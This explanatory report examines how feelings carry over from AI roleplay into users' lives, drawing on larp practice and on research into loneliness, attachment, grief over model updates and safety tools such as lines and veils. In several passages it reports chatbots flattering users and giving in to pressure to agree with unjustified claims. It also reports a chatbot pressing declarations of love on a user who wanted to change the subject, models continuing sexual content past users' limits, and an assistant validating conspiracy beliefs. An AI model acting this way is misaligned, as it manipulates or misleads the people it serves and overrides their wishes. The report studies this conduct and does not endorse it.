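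The conversation also complicates the idea of "yes, and yes". Roose tried several times to change the subject from love, but the chatbot kept returning to it, affirming the plot he had helped to start even though he no longer wanted it. This can happen in deliberate roleplay too. One of the 16 users interviewed for *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) said that characters sometimes became "too sexual or suggestive" when the user wasn't looking for that.

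### Are newer models still so agreeable?

The Bing conversation took place several model generations ago, but recent models still agree with users too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of five exchanges. A simulated user pressed each model to agree with something unjustified. The models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of these conversations, and almost all the failures came later than the first reply. Telling GPT-6-Astra to put accuracy first reduced its rate from 27% to 3%, but made it more likely to ignore or misrepresent the user's feelings. Agreeableness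 therefore depends partly on a model's instructions. In AI roleplay these include the character sheet, so a user may be able to make Brandt more stubborn by editing it.

Neither study tested roleplay, where agreeing with the user isn't the same as agreeing with the user's character. A jealous mafia boss can contradict the heroine in every line and still give the user the scene they wanted. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the resistance that "yes, and" needs. The researchers had models play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, while other models deducted points for lines that didn't fit. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with the largest drop between flawed but decent characters and egoists, who put their own interests first. The models also tended to replace a schemer's subtle manipulation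 with plain aggression. The study used the leading models of 2025, and newer ones may play selfish characters better.

An agreeable partner should make relationship bleed more likely. One of Deng and colleagues' interviewees said that a character "will never be tired of giving you tips", unlike a real person. Real people may seem worse by comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports this effect, comparing an AI designed to support users' views with a neutral one. But the study used ordinary conversation, so the effect can't be attributed to roleplay.

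Bleed from the user's own character might be weaker with such a partner. If Wil learns patience by ruining bindings, Ruth may take some of that patience to work, but she has little to take except praise if every binding turns out beautifully.

Users may also learn to discount the praise. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make choices such as how to invest money or how much to give away. A chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the option a person already favoured than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than they did without it. Conlon and Schwardmann think users allow for the level of flattery they are used to. They also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy. But someone who discounts a chatbot's investment advice may not discount Brandt's pride in an apprentice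 they have played for three months.

Unpleasant characters can also cause bleed. One of Deng and colleagues' interviewees started a chat to vent, but the character was harsh and its increasingly toxic replies made the user angrier. The character stayed "in my head" afterwards, and the user became more likely to answer bluntly when someone had "crossed the line". The user clearly describes behaviour carrying over from an AI character, but anger at the replies could explain this even if the user wasn't playing a role.

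Deng and colleagues also had 102 experienced users talk to characters for a week and rate their mood with emojis. They divided the users into four groups by their levels of depression, loneliness and anxiety. With mentors and supportive friends, each group's average mood rose by 0.25 to 0.75 points. With antagonists and romantic partners, the changes ranged from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.17. The ratings measured mood during play, not bleed, and users chose their own characters, but the results suggest that supportive characters have more predictable effects than hostile or romantic ones.

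### Drift, memory and rewriting

A larper might play a character badly, but the character will probably be recognisable as the same person throughout a weekend game. A language model's character can gradually change or fade, which researchers call persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. One suggested cause is that the original instructions influence the model less as the conversation gets longer.

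Drift also affects newer models. *ContextEcho* (2026) found it across 23 models from ten organisations, though some drifted almost immediately and one hardly changed. These were coding sessions, so the persona was the usual AI assistant. *ArcANE* (2026) reports that roleplay characters often lose their personality and start to give generic replies. A generic Brandt should cause less bleed because he would have less personality for Ruth to miss or imitate. But Ruth might respond by rewriting his lines, which would bring more of her own life into the story.

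Models also have trouble tracking changes in a person. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on what users preferred after life events had changed their preferences. The best model answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and all 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than random mistakes would explain. In a long story, Brandt might keep treating Wil as a clumsy beginner after months of practice. This could keep Ruth in her old role or just irritate her, and nobody has tested which is more likely.

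An AI character can also claim to know things outside its own perspective, as *Staying In Character* (2026) describes. Brandt might, for example, respond to something Wil muttered alone in the yard. Larpers can keep secrets from one another, so guessing what another character is hiding takes real insight. But the model may only be using a line the user typed earlier. A user who forgets this could feel deeply understood, which would encourage relationship bleed.

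Rerolling and editing could either weaken or strengthen bleed. Users can delete a line that would have hurt them, and each reroll reminds them that the character could just as easily have said something else. Both should weaken bleed. But these tools also let users remove every setback. *How to mitigate Bleed* includes one contributor's observation that MUSH players who want a "better" life than their stressful real one take failures especially hard and begin to avoid risks. If such players removed every failure from their roleplay with an AI character, the story would contrast even more with their daily lives, and the ethnographer who followed larpers in Italy and Spain found stronger bleed in people who felt that contrast sharply.

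### The missing player

A person playing a character knows things that the character doesn't. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) gives the example of two Dungeons & Dragons players, Roberta and Callum, who play a ruthless queen and a bard. Each player has an idea of what both characters are like and updates it when a character does something surprising. If the bard began discussing the equations of fluid flow, Roberta could break character and ask whether this belonged in the game. Callum's answer might include facts that aren't in the story, such as that he is bored or has had a terrible day.

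Ruth can ask Brandt to speak out of character too, but the same model will generate the answer, mostly from the same text. If the answer is "I loved that scene", it doesn't come from a second player who enjoyed the scene while playing a grumpy bookbinder. This is a problem even if language models turn out to have minds, because Ruth would still have no independent way to check the answer.

The Bing conversation shows how easily a model can change voices. When Roose interrupted the love story by asking the chatbot to return to search mode and help him buy a rake, its replies immediately became professional, but they returned to declarations of love before the conversation ended. A person could hardly have switched like that without an awkward explanation.

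The ordinary assistant may also be a character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an argument by the writer nostalgebraist that AI companies have only sketched the assistant's personality, leaving the model to fill it in from patterns in its training. If so, a user who leaves the fiction meets a second persona, which can also drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far models' internal activity moved from its usual assistant state during simulated conversations. It stayed close during coding and writing but moved much further when the simulated user was working through emotional problems. The out-of-character voice might therefore be least steady when an upset user asks for it, although the experiment didn't test people stepping out of a roleplay.

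A character's instructions can also forbid the model from speaking out of character. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a test of how well models stick to assigned roles, includes a villain who must never acknowledge that the exchange is a game or mention safety rules, and it counts any such remark as a clear breach. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) instead proposes a "Roleplay mode" label, a different look for the fictional character and an exit button that is always visible. These would show users which persona they are talking to, but wouldn't give them another player behind the character, as larp does.

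An AI character has no human player behind it, which removes one common target of bleed. In Montola's study, a man who had played a cowed husband remained somewhat afraid of the person who had played his tormentor.

But meeting the player is also how larpers correct such feelings. At supper, they may find that the man who played the tyrant is a friendly accountant. Bowman's interviewees often recommended getting to know the other players, which Ruth can't do with Brandt. MUSH players are somewhere in between. One contributor to the forum discussion warned that text makes it easy to forget the human on the other end, and that people who seem malicious are usually just thoughtless or forgetful. A MUSH player can check by messaging the other player privately, but Ruth can only ask the model that produced Brandt.

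## When does bleed from AI roleplay become harmful?

Bleed from AI roleplay becomes harmful when it makes users lose something they need or want to keep. A workable test is to check for four signs: the user can't control how much they play, play displaces sleep, work or other people, the user changes in ways they don't want, or distress lasts long after the scene. One sign is enough if it is serious. Strong feeling alone is not a sign, since some of the larpers Montola studied shook or felt sick and were still glad they had played. Harm may also occur without strong feeling, for example when a user loses two hours of sleep a night to play.

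The table applies the test to Ruth, the billing clerk in the invented example, who plays the apprentice Wil opposite an AI character called Brandt.

| Sign | Strong but harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Ruth looks forward to the workshop all afternoon | Wil's worries wear her out and she decides to take a week off, but she reopens the story every night |
| Displacement | She plays instead of watching television | She stops visiting her sister because an evening away feels like deserting Brandt |
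| Unwanted change in the self | Wil's cheek makes her bolder at work, and she likes it | Wil's fear of the guild makes her too timid to report a billing error |
| Lasting distress | She cries when Brandt falls ill and feels fine by morning | Two months after Brandt's death in the story, she still sleeps badly and avoids her friends |

The first two signs can appear without any bleed. If Ruth plays until two in the morning because there is always another scene, AI roleplay is keeping her up, but bleed isn't the reason. If she stays up because she shares Wil's guilt over an unfinished binding, bleed is at least part of the reason. A bedtime alarm might solve the first problem but do little for the second.

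Only the user can say whether a change is unwanted, but users can misjudge how roleplay affects them. The Character.AI user who spent almost seven hours a day on the platform believed for a time it was a magic cure. Sleep, attendance at work and contact with friends are better evidence of those effects because other people can observe them.

The test has no exact cut-offs, and a questionnaire might not provide good ones. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a study of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. That category is too broad to distinguish users who are suffering from those who are just enthusiastic.

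### Loneliness after weeks or months

The main experiments on chatbots and wellbeing concern general use, not roleplay. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the best-known one, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They recruited people online, paid them $100 each and registered their research questions in advance. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal conversations, do non-personal tasks or talk about whatever they liked. The 981 participants used it for four weeks, averaging about five minutes a day.

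Participants assigned to have personal conversations ended the month slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though this advantage shrank among heavy users. Whatever their group, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less with other people.

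The researchers randomised the type of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk. Some may have talked longer because they were already lonelier. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people lonelier. Five minutes a day for four weeks is a little over two hours, about as long as an active Character.AI user spends on the service in an average day.

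A larger experiment did include people without an assigned chatbot. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers in the CESifo economics network followed 12,365 French adults for 28 days and asked half of them to hold personal conversations with chatbots. These participants enjoyed the conversations but reported more loneliness at the end. Enjoying the conversations therefore doesn't rule out harm, although a small average rise in loneliness doesn't mean that any particular user was harmed.

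A third experiment found no such effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that using a companion chatbot for 21 days had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it affected their relationships with family and friends more. These reports reflect what participants believed about the chatbot's influence, and people who think of a chatbot as a friend may also be more likely to believe it influences them.

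The longest of these studies, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. It tested whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness and whether loneliness predicted later chatbot use. When people used social chatbots more, they later reported more loneliness, but only on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict a significant decline, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

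The researchers call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. The case that chatbots increase loneliness depends on the weaker of their two measures, and a divorce or a move to a new city could increase both loneliness and chatbot use. The study also didn't separate people who played characters from people who talked as themselves. A user in a long adventure story may have no interest in companionship, so these results may not apply to that user.

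### Attachment and addiction

In everyday speech, Ruth is attached to Brandt if she is fond of him. But psychologists who study attachment look for four things: wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, relying on them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and feeling distress at separation. Ruth misses Brandt when she is away, which fits the last, but that alone doesn't make him an attachment figure.

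Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues applied this definition to existing research in a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. According to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026), they examined 12 studies of social robots, scripted chatbots and newer chatbots built on language models, and concluded that none established true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, though people could find a chatbot meaningful without either.

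One of the 12 was a survey of students who used the companion app Replika. Of these students, 90% said they were lonely, and 90% felt moderate or high social support from the chatbot. Those who felt supported may have been attached to the chatbot, but people can also feel supported without being attached.

The review shows that researchers have often used clinical words for things they hadn't measured, but it isn't strong evidence that attachment and addiction don't occur. It covers few studies, and the team describes the set as incomplete. The original search records hadn't survived, so the team rechecked each source, removing two and adding one they had missed. The review also covers technologies as different as animal-like care robots and chat apps, and it isn't a review of roleplay.

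There is also no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, as *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes. Some researchers borrow criteria for gambling or gaming addiction, which can make an enthusiastic user look ill if the questions are mostly about how often they think of the chatbot.

People can still lose control without having a recognised disorder. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* covers an analysis of 334 posts and comments from 14 online forums, in which users described chatbots dominating their thoughts and failed attempts to quit. One of the three patterns was escapist roleplay, so this is one of the few studies in this report that address roleplay directly. The researchers traced the problem partly to how easily users can get any scenario they want. Larpers, by contrast, have to wait for the next event and rely on other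 players to take the roles their scenario needs.

In a similar analysis of 318 posts by teenagers, reported in Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*, researchers found all six components of behavioural addiction across the posts as a whole. This doesn't show that any one teenager had all six. For an individual user, it is more useful to ask a narrower question, such as whether they managed to stop on the evenings when they meant to.

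### When a companion's personality changes

In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed its erotic roleplay feature. The Italian data protection authority had raised concerns about minors, but the change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy. Some of them experienced their companion's refusals as romantic rejection.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues have studied this episode in two papers. The first, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), argues that users grieved because they felt their companion had lost its identity, even though it still had the same name and face.

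The paper supports this with an experiment on a broader sample of AI companion users, comparing reactions to an unchanged companion with reactions to one that had become colder. Giving users the option of returning to the original reduced the sense of lost identity, but users of the colder companion still scored 70 on average for lost identity, compared with 23 for the unchanged one. Their mourning scores were 39 and 16, a difference of 0.92 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider large. Changes also caused mourning when they didn't straightforwardly make the app worse.

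The experiment shows that a company's decision can cause this reaction, which posts from angry customers alone can't establish. It doesn't show how often mourning disrupts someone's life or how long it lasts, and a user could mourn intensely for an evening and then download a different app.

The second paper, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026, compares Replika's update with a change to ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and users found the new model colder and less flattering. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports that De Freitas's team analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each update.

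| Measure | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

After the two updates, posts expressing sadness and anger about loss became more common on both forums. Users wrote that the chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Negative posts increased about twice as much for Replika, which De Freitas connects with the app's focus on intimate relationships. But OpenAI had announced its change beforehand and Replika had not, so two updates aren't enough to tell how much of the difference was due to intimacy and how much to surprise.

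A post complaining about the loss of a paid feature counts as negative even if the writer isn't grieving. An update can also draw in people who seldom posted before, so the posts from the two months may not come from the same users. The mental health percentages cover only posts that already expressed loss, and they are based on words such as "depressed", not diagnoses. De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users are self-selected and that some may have had fewer offline friends to begin with.

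De Freitas doesn't see attachment itself as the problem, and says it can give people security and make them more resilient. He worries that it leaves users vulnerable to a company's decisions. Under the working test, bleed is harmful if someone who lost a companion of two years still can't sleep or has withdrawn from friends months later, but not if they are only sad for a week. A 30-day study is too short to detect such lasting effects.

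Other research describes the same reaction. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied 1,482 posts from #Keep4o, a campaign to bring back GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, users mourned the model much as people mourn a dead friend. But the people who joined the campaign are likely to be those who missed the model most, so the study doesn't show how common this reaction is. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for a time, which gave users the kind of option to go back that De Freitas had tested.

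Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, reviewed 14 studies of users whose AI companions had been changed or shut down. Some users exported their old chats and tried to rebuild the companion on another platform, while others avoided chatbots altogether. Friends often made the loss harder by treating it as trivial. The team rated 13 of the 14 studies as high-quality. The review included only studies of disrupted companions and searched only for open-access articles. It can describe these users' grief, but it doesn't show how common grief is among all users whose companions change.

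How users explain a technical change to their AI companion seems to affect how much it distresses them. A forum summary of MIT Media Lab research, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, describes an analysis of posts from five communities, including one for Character.AI. Many users saw the companion as separate from the company and model that hosted it, so they could believe that it still existed but that the company had silenced it. The researchers concluded that distress depended more on such interpretations than on the change itself.

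Roleplayers can also explain the loss within the story. If a new model makes Brandt sound like a customer service agent, Ruth could write that he has had a stroke and that Wil must now run the workshop. This might comfort her, or it might give her a second thing to grieve. Nobody has compared roleplayers who did this with those who didn't.

None of this research establishes that the grief was bleed. Replika called its feature erotic roleplay, but many people talk to Replika as themselves, and the word counts don't distinguish them from users who played characters.

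The sale of Character.AI may soon produce another case. Under-18s' accounts will not transfer to the new owner, so some teenagers will lose stories they have spent months on, and they may have less say than adults about where to go next.

### How rare are distorted beliefs?

Published cases of delusion, such as that of the recruiter Allan Brooks, do not show how common distorted beliefs are. The best available estimate comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic and academic researchers studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude.

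The researchers used Clio, a privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, to rate each conversation for "reality distortion potential", meaning its potential to lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming that strangers are persecuting them. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases (fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample). About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

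These rates measure risk rather than actual delusion, because the researchers could see that Claude had encouraged a belief but usually couldn't see whether the user accepted it. In some conversations, they could see that users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated and acted on them. Other users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Larpers say something similar to separate themselves from a character, but these users had sent the messages to real people.

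A rate per conversation also differs from a rate per person. If 1,000 people have 100 conversations each, and 100 of the 100,000 conversations are severe, then 100 people could have had one severe conversation each, or one person could have had all 100. The second case would be much rarer but probably more dangerous. The researchers rated each conversation separately, so they can't show how a belief develops over months of the same story.

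Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions more positively than average. Among conversations that users submitted with feedback, the share with this potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed.

These findings are hard to apply to AI roleplay because Claude is a general assistant that most people use for other things. Roleplay could also look more dangerous in a transcript than it is. The researchers found users who called Claude "Master" or "owner" and asked its permission for basic decisions. In a story about a servant, "Master" is just dialogue. A user who also asks for permission to spend their own money is more worrying, because the character's authority then extends to their real life. Sharma and colleagues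 likewise stress that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself.

In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose that intensive chatbot use can reinforce false beliefs in vulnerable people and occasionally contribute to psychotic symptoms. Their article is a viewpoint that draws on early clinical observations. It gives reason to take sudden changes in belief seriously, but it does not estimate the risk to an ordinary roleplayer.

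### The death of Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, especially one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*.

In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that they had released a product that was unsafe for minors, that its design had made her son dependent on it, and that this had contributed to his death. The defendants contested the case. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to go ahead. At that stage the judge had to decide only whether the allegations would support a case if they were true.

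The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no trial tested the evidence and no court decided whether the platform caused or contributed to his death. The settlement neither proves nor refutes the allegations.

*Chatting with Fictional Characters Generated by AI* (2025), a Virginia Tech case study of a death that matches these details, describes the boy's relationship with the character as a parasocial attachment. It argues that AI isn't inherently malicious and that people often use it to cope with loneliness in a society that offers too little support. That may be true of many users, but it doesn't settle what a company owes a child who uses its product to cope.

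Suicide seldom has a single cause, and one case can't show how much each influence mattered. The case also doesn't establish that bleed was involved. Public accounts focus on his attachment to an AI character and don't show whether playing a role himself had any separate effect. The case does show that a user in a fictional exchange may be in real danger, so a platform can't treat every mention of death as part of the story.

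### Who is most at risk?

The most relevant evidence comes from a Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) reports that the risk of companions reinforcing loneliness was greatest for people with limited social networks. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports poor wellbeing among people with few social contacts who used the platform to make virtual friends. Although the platform is made for playing with characters, the study's findings are mainly about companionship and may not apply to someone with few friends who writes detective stories there.

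Other studies suggest more specific risk factors. Dolan cites research in which people who worried about rejection reported more problematic chatbot use, especially if they saw the chatbot as human. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026), a survey of 277 people with AI companions, found that attachment style and age affected how people formed intimate relationships with their companions. Loneliness alone is therefore only a rough predictor of who will become deeply involved.

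In the forum study that PsyPost covers, people prone to maladaptive daydreaming seemed especially vulnerable to the roleplay pattern. Maladaptive daydreamers spend so long in vivid fantasies that the rest of their lives suffers. The link is plausible because AI roleplay lets them continue a fantasy with a partner at any time, but they might have spent just as many hours daydreaming without it.

The main rival explanation for most of the evidence on harm is that people who are already in trouble may seek out intense roleplay. Researchers at Aalto University compared Replika users' Reddit posts with those of other groups and found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that they also interviewed 18 users, who often said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a breakup.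 People who start using a companion at such a time are likely to write sadder posts than others, even if the companion is helping.

The 12-month study also supports this explanation, since people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. But in the French experiment, the researchers chose who would talk to a chatbot, so lonely people's preference for chatbots can't explain the rise in loneliness. De Freitas's experiment shows that changing a companion causes mourning in people who already have one. The rival explanation is much harder to rule out for claims about heavy roleplay, because no experiment has assigned people to months of it.

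Both explanations could also be true of the same person. Suppose Ruth's father dies, and she starts the workshop story because she can't sleep. The story didn't cause her insomnia, and for a few weeks it may be the best part of her night. But if six months later she is still awake at three every morning because Wil can't bear to leave Brandt alone, the story has become one of the causes. Someone who asked only when her insomnia began, or only whether she enjoyed playing, would miss this.

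Vulnerable users may also be the ones who gain most. Deng and colleagues found that supportive characters improved users' average mood regardless of how depressed, lonely or anxious they were. Keeping all unhappy people away from AI roleplay would therefore deprive many of them of something useful. It makes more sense to watch for the four signs, especially in users who have few people around to notice them.

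## Which preparations before play could carry over to AI roleplay?

Users can carry over any preparation they can write down, such as a list of unwanted topics, as long as the model keeps receiving and following it. Preparations that depend on other people, such as workshops and promises not to judge one another, do not carry over well. Even in larp, nobody knows how much these preparations protect players. Haarman (2025) writes in the editorial *Special Issue on Consent in Analog Role-Playing Games* that the question of whether safety tools can limit harm "remains unanswered".

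### Content lists, and lines and veils

A content list names the sensitive material a game may include, such as torture or the death of a child, so that people can decide whether to sign up. Some organisers call it an ingredients list and present the material as an attraction. Montola's interviews offer weak support for content lists, since nobody regretted playing the scenario whose players had read the whole booklet first.

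Lines and veils let players set limits themselves. Bowman and Hugaas, in *Philosophies of Psychological Safety in Analog Role-playing Game Discourses*, trace them to *Sex and Sorcery*, a 2003 roleplaying supplement by the designer Ron Edwards. A line keeps something out of the story, while a veil lets it happen off-stage. If a group draws a line at torture, nobody in the story tortures anyone. If it draws a veil over torture, the guards lead the prisoner away and the next scene begins the following morning.

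Tabletop groups often set these limits in a Session 0, a meeting before a long campaign at which everyone speaks out of character. *Safety and Community Container Setting*, a textbook chapter by Bowman, Diakolambrianou and colleagues, describes the process. The players agree on the tone and themes, then list what they would love to see and what they want to veto. They may also use a checklist from *Consent in Gaming*, a free guide from 2019, and mark each topic green (welcome), yellow (acceptable under certain conditions) or red (never). Nobody has to give reasons. The meeting also lets players find out whether they want incompatible games before they put months into one.

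Ruth, the billing clerk in the invented example, could do most of this alone in ten minutes. She might set a line against anyone mocking a deaf character and a veil over the guild's punishments. A content list is harder because whoever writes it has to know what the story will contain. A character's creator can warn users that the character is jealous, but not that the model will introduce a plague in the sixth week.

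Human groups have this problem too. Bowman and colleagues accept that informed consent isn't always possible in improvised play, and that players may discover a trauma trigger only when it comes up in a scene. Spencer (2025) adds in *Beyond Consent* that some people play horror games partly to find their limits, so they can't state them beforehand.

The tools can also upset people. One player found that lines, veils and similar "no questions asked" rules resembled the way abusers silence their victims. This led to the Luxton technique, in which the group agrees to talk openly about trauma that comes up during play. A form could let such a user write about their trauma, but it couldn't provide a group willing to listen.

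### Workshops and agreed intensity

Before *Just a Little Lovin'*, a larp about the effect of HIV and AIDS on a New York community in the early 1980s, players spend a day in workshops. In a typical workshop, the organisers explain the safety techniques, and players practise them and negotiate how far to take violence or romance. Bowman and colleagues believe that players are much more likely to use a technique they have physically rehearsed, but they give no figures.

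Groups can also agree on how intense the play should be. Bowman and Hugaas describe three zones. Green play stays within a person's comfort zone, yellow play is uncomfortable in a way the person can learn from, and red play, which some players enjoy, approaches or crosses the person's firm limits. The same scene can be green for one player and red for another, and a player's zones can change during a game, so the instruction "keep it yellow" would give a model very little information. Ruth would have to describe what she means, for example that the bookbinder Brandt may shout at her character Wil but must never threaten to dismiss him.

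The nearest equivalent of a workshop in AI roleplay is a trial scene. Before starting the story, Ruth could test whether the scene cuts away in time when a guild inspector arrives to punish an apprentice. She could reroll it five times without tiring or embarrassing anyone. But a trial scene can't show what the model will generate after three months. It also lacks the social effect of a workshop, where players see others taking limits seriously. Bowman and Hugaas write that some players then feel safe for the whole game, even if nobody uses the safety techniques.

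### Choosing a character and planning for bleed

Larp theory suggests that players who want less bleed should choose a character unlike themselves, but the small Dungeons & Dragons study suggested the opposite. Choosing a character who differs on one sore point may be more useful than choosing one with a wholly different personality. A newly divorced player could choose a character who has their temper and sense of humour but has never married.

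AI users choose both their own character and the one the AI plays, so they have to consider how closely each resembles a real person. Ruth could make Wil very different from herself and still make Brandt closely resemble her late father. The Dungeons & Dragons study varied only the players' own characters, so it can't show how much Brandt's resemblance to her father matters. In larp, organisers may help with casting. Bowman and colleagues recommend a system in which players can ask, without giving reasons, not to play a close relationship with a particular person. Ruth has no organiser to help her, so she would have to notice for herself that Brandt was becoming like her father.

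Some larp organisers plan for emotional harm with risk assessment, a method borrowed from fields such as aircraft manufacturing. They list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each problem is, and remove the hazard, change the plan or tell players how to reduce the risk. Before starting an AI roleplay session, Ruth might expect some low moods at breakfast and decide to accept them. If she thinks she is likely to play past midnight, she might also choose a time to stop.

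Bowman and Hugaas warn that ranking risks this way can make rare but severe psychological harm seem unimportant. Ruth could also write down what would make her quit, such as missing work, and give her sister a copy. Her sister could notice missed visits that Ruth had excused. This part of the plan concerns Ruth's life, so she doesn't need to share it with the model.

### Do safety tools spoil immersion?

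Some players object that safety tools restrict their creativity and pull them out of the story. Others worry that constant talk of safety makes people timid, and prefer what they call brave spaces. Bowman and Hugaas accept that a workshop can have this effect if people practise only how to say no. They suggest that players also practise asking for the scenes they want.

The main reply is that worrying about other players also spoils immersion. People who trust the group can stop monitoring how others see them and focus on their characters. Bowman and colleagues write that in their experience, safety tools help players take risks "the vast majority of the time".

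Bowman and Hugaas, who have done safety work at larps for years, acknowledge that they are not neutral about it. They also mention survivor bias, since a community that asks only its current members about its methods won't hear from those who left. Explicit rules make some players feel less safe, and limits can exclude experiences that players would have valued. One of the editorial's writers would normally have refused to play out a harsh rejection, but found it cathartic when it happened in a larp.

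The objection is weaker for AI roleplay because Ruth can prepare before the story starts and without interrupting anyone else's scene. She may still worry about spoiling the plot. Spencer discusses the game scholar Evan Torner's distinction between knowing what kinds of things may happen and knowing the details. Players can agree to a betrayal without learning who will commit it or when. In the workshop, Ruth could likewise ask for a traitor and let the model choose the character. However, the model may not choose one until it generates the scene, so the earlier clues may not point to anyone.

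### What could a setup screen record?

A setup screen could collect these decisions before the first scene:

| Preparation | What Ruth might enter | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Content list | "Show me the creator's warnings" | The model adds something the creator didn't foresee |
| Line | "Nobody mocks a deaf character" | A new customer does so in the third month |
| Veil | "The guild's punishments happen off-stage" | Wil's friend describes one in detail afterwards |
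| Intensity | "Brandt is stern but never threatens to dismiss Wil" | Brandt becomes bland or increasingly harsh |
| Character distance | "Brandt is not a father to Wil" | Ruth's own edits turn him into one |
| Plan for bleed | "I stop at eleven" | Ruth keeps playing |

The first five entries can only have an effect if they are in the text that the platform sends to the model. If Ruth types them as her opening message, they may drop out along with the early scenes once the story is too long for the model's working memory. A platform could prevent this by storing the entries separately and adding them to the text for every reply. They would take up little space compared with a long character definition.

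The model may still break a limit that is in its context, for example because of persona drift or because the character's creator wrote something incompatible with the limit. The character definition might describe a man who never accepts a refusal, while the user's agreement rules out coercion. Unless the platform has specified which takes priority, the model could follow either. In a larp, the organiser would settle such a conflict before play. A platform could do so by ranking the user's limits above the creator's description, and could also have a second model check each reply before the user sees it. This check would probably work better for a banned topic than for intensity, which depends on the whole scene.

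Users have reported these failures. One person in Namvarpour and colleagues' sample set up a character as a parent, but the chatbot kept making the relationship sexual. Another played a woman who was interested only in women, but a male character still pursued her. A third told the chatbot during an unwanted flirtation that they were underage, and the sexual language continued. It isn't clear from these accounts whether the creators' instructions, drift or the model's training was responsible. Better setup screens would help only if the model hadn't received the limits or had followed other instructions instead.

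Existing checklists also leave out questions about AI itself. *Adventurers and Algorithms*, Hirt and Lee's analysis of 326 comments on five Reddit posts about AI in tabletop games, recommends that consent surveys cover AI because some players were disappointed to discover that their game master had used it. Ruth already knows that a model generates Brandt's lines, but she might want to know whether Brandt's creator can rewrite him and who can read her chats.

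### Consent when only one party can be hurt

Consent protects every player in a larp, but in AI roleplay the user is the only participant who can clearly be hurt, since it's uncertain whether language models have feelings. Ruth therefore doesn't have to negotiate her limits, and she can change them whenever she likes.

This removes some of the pressures that distort consent between people. Haarman describes Femia's study of Reddit posts, in which some tabletop players put up with behaviour they hated from game masters because they were desperate to play. Bowman and Hugaas add that high-status players may find it easier to use safety techniques than newcomers do. Ruth has no group to please, but if she is very attached to Brandt, she may put up with scenes she dislikes to keep him.

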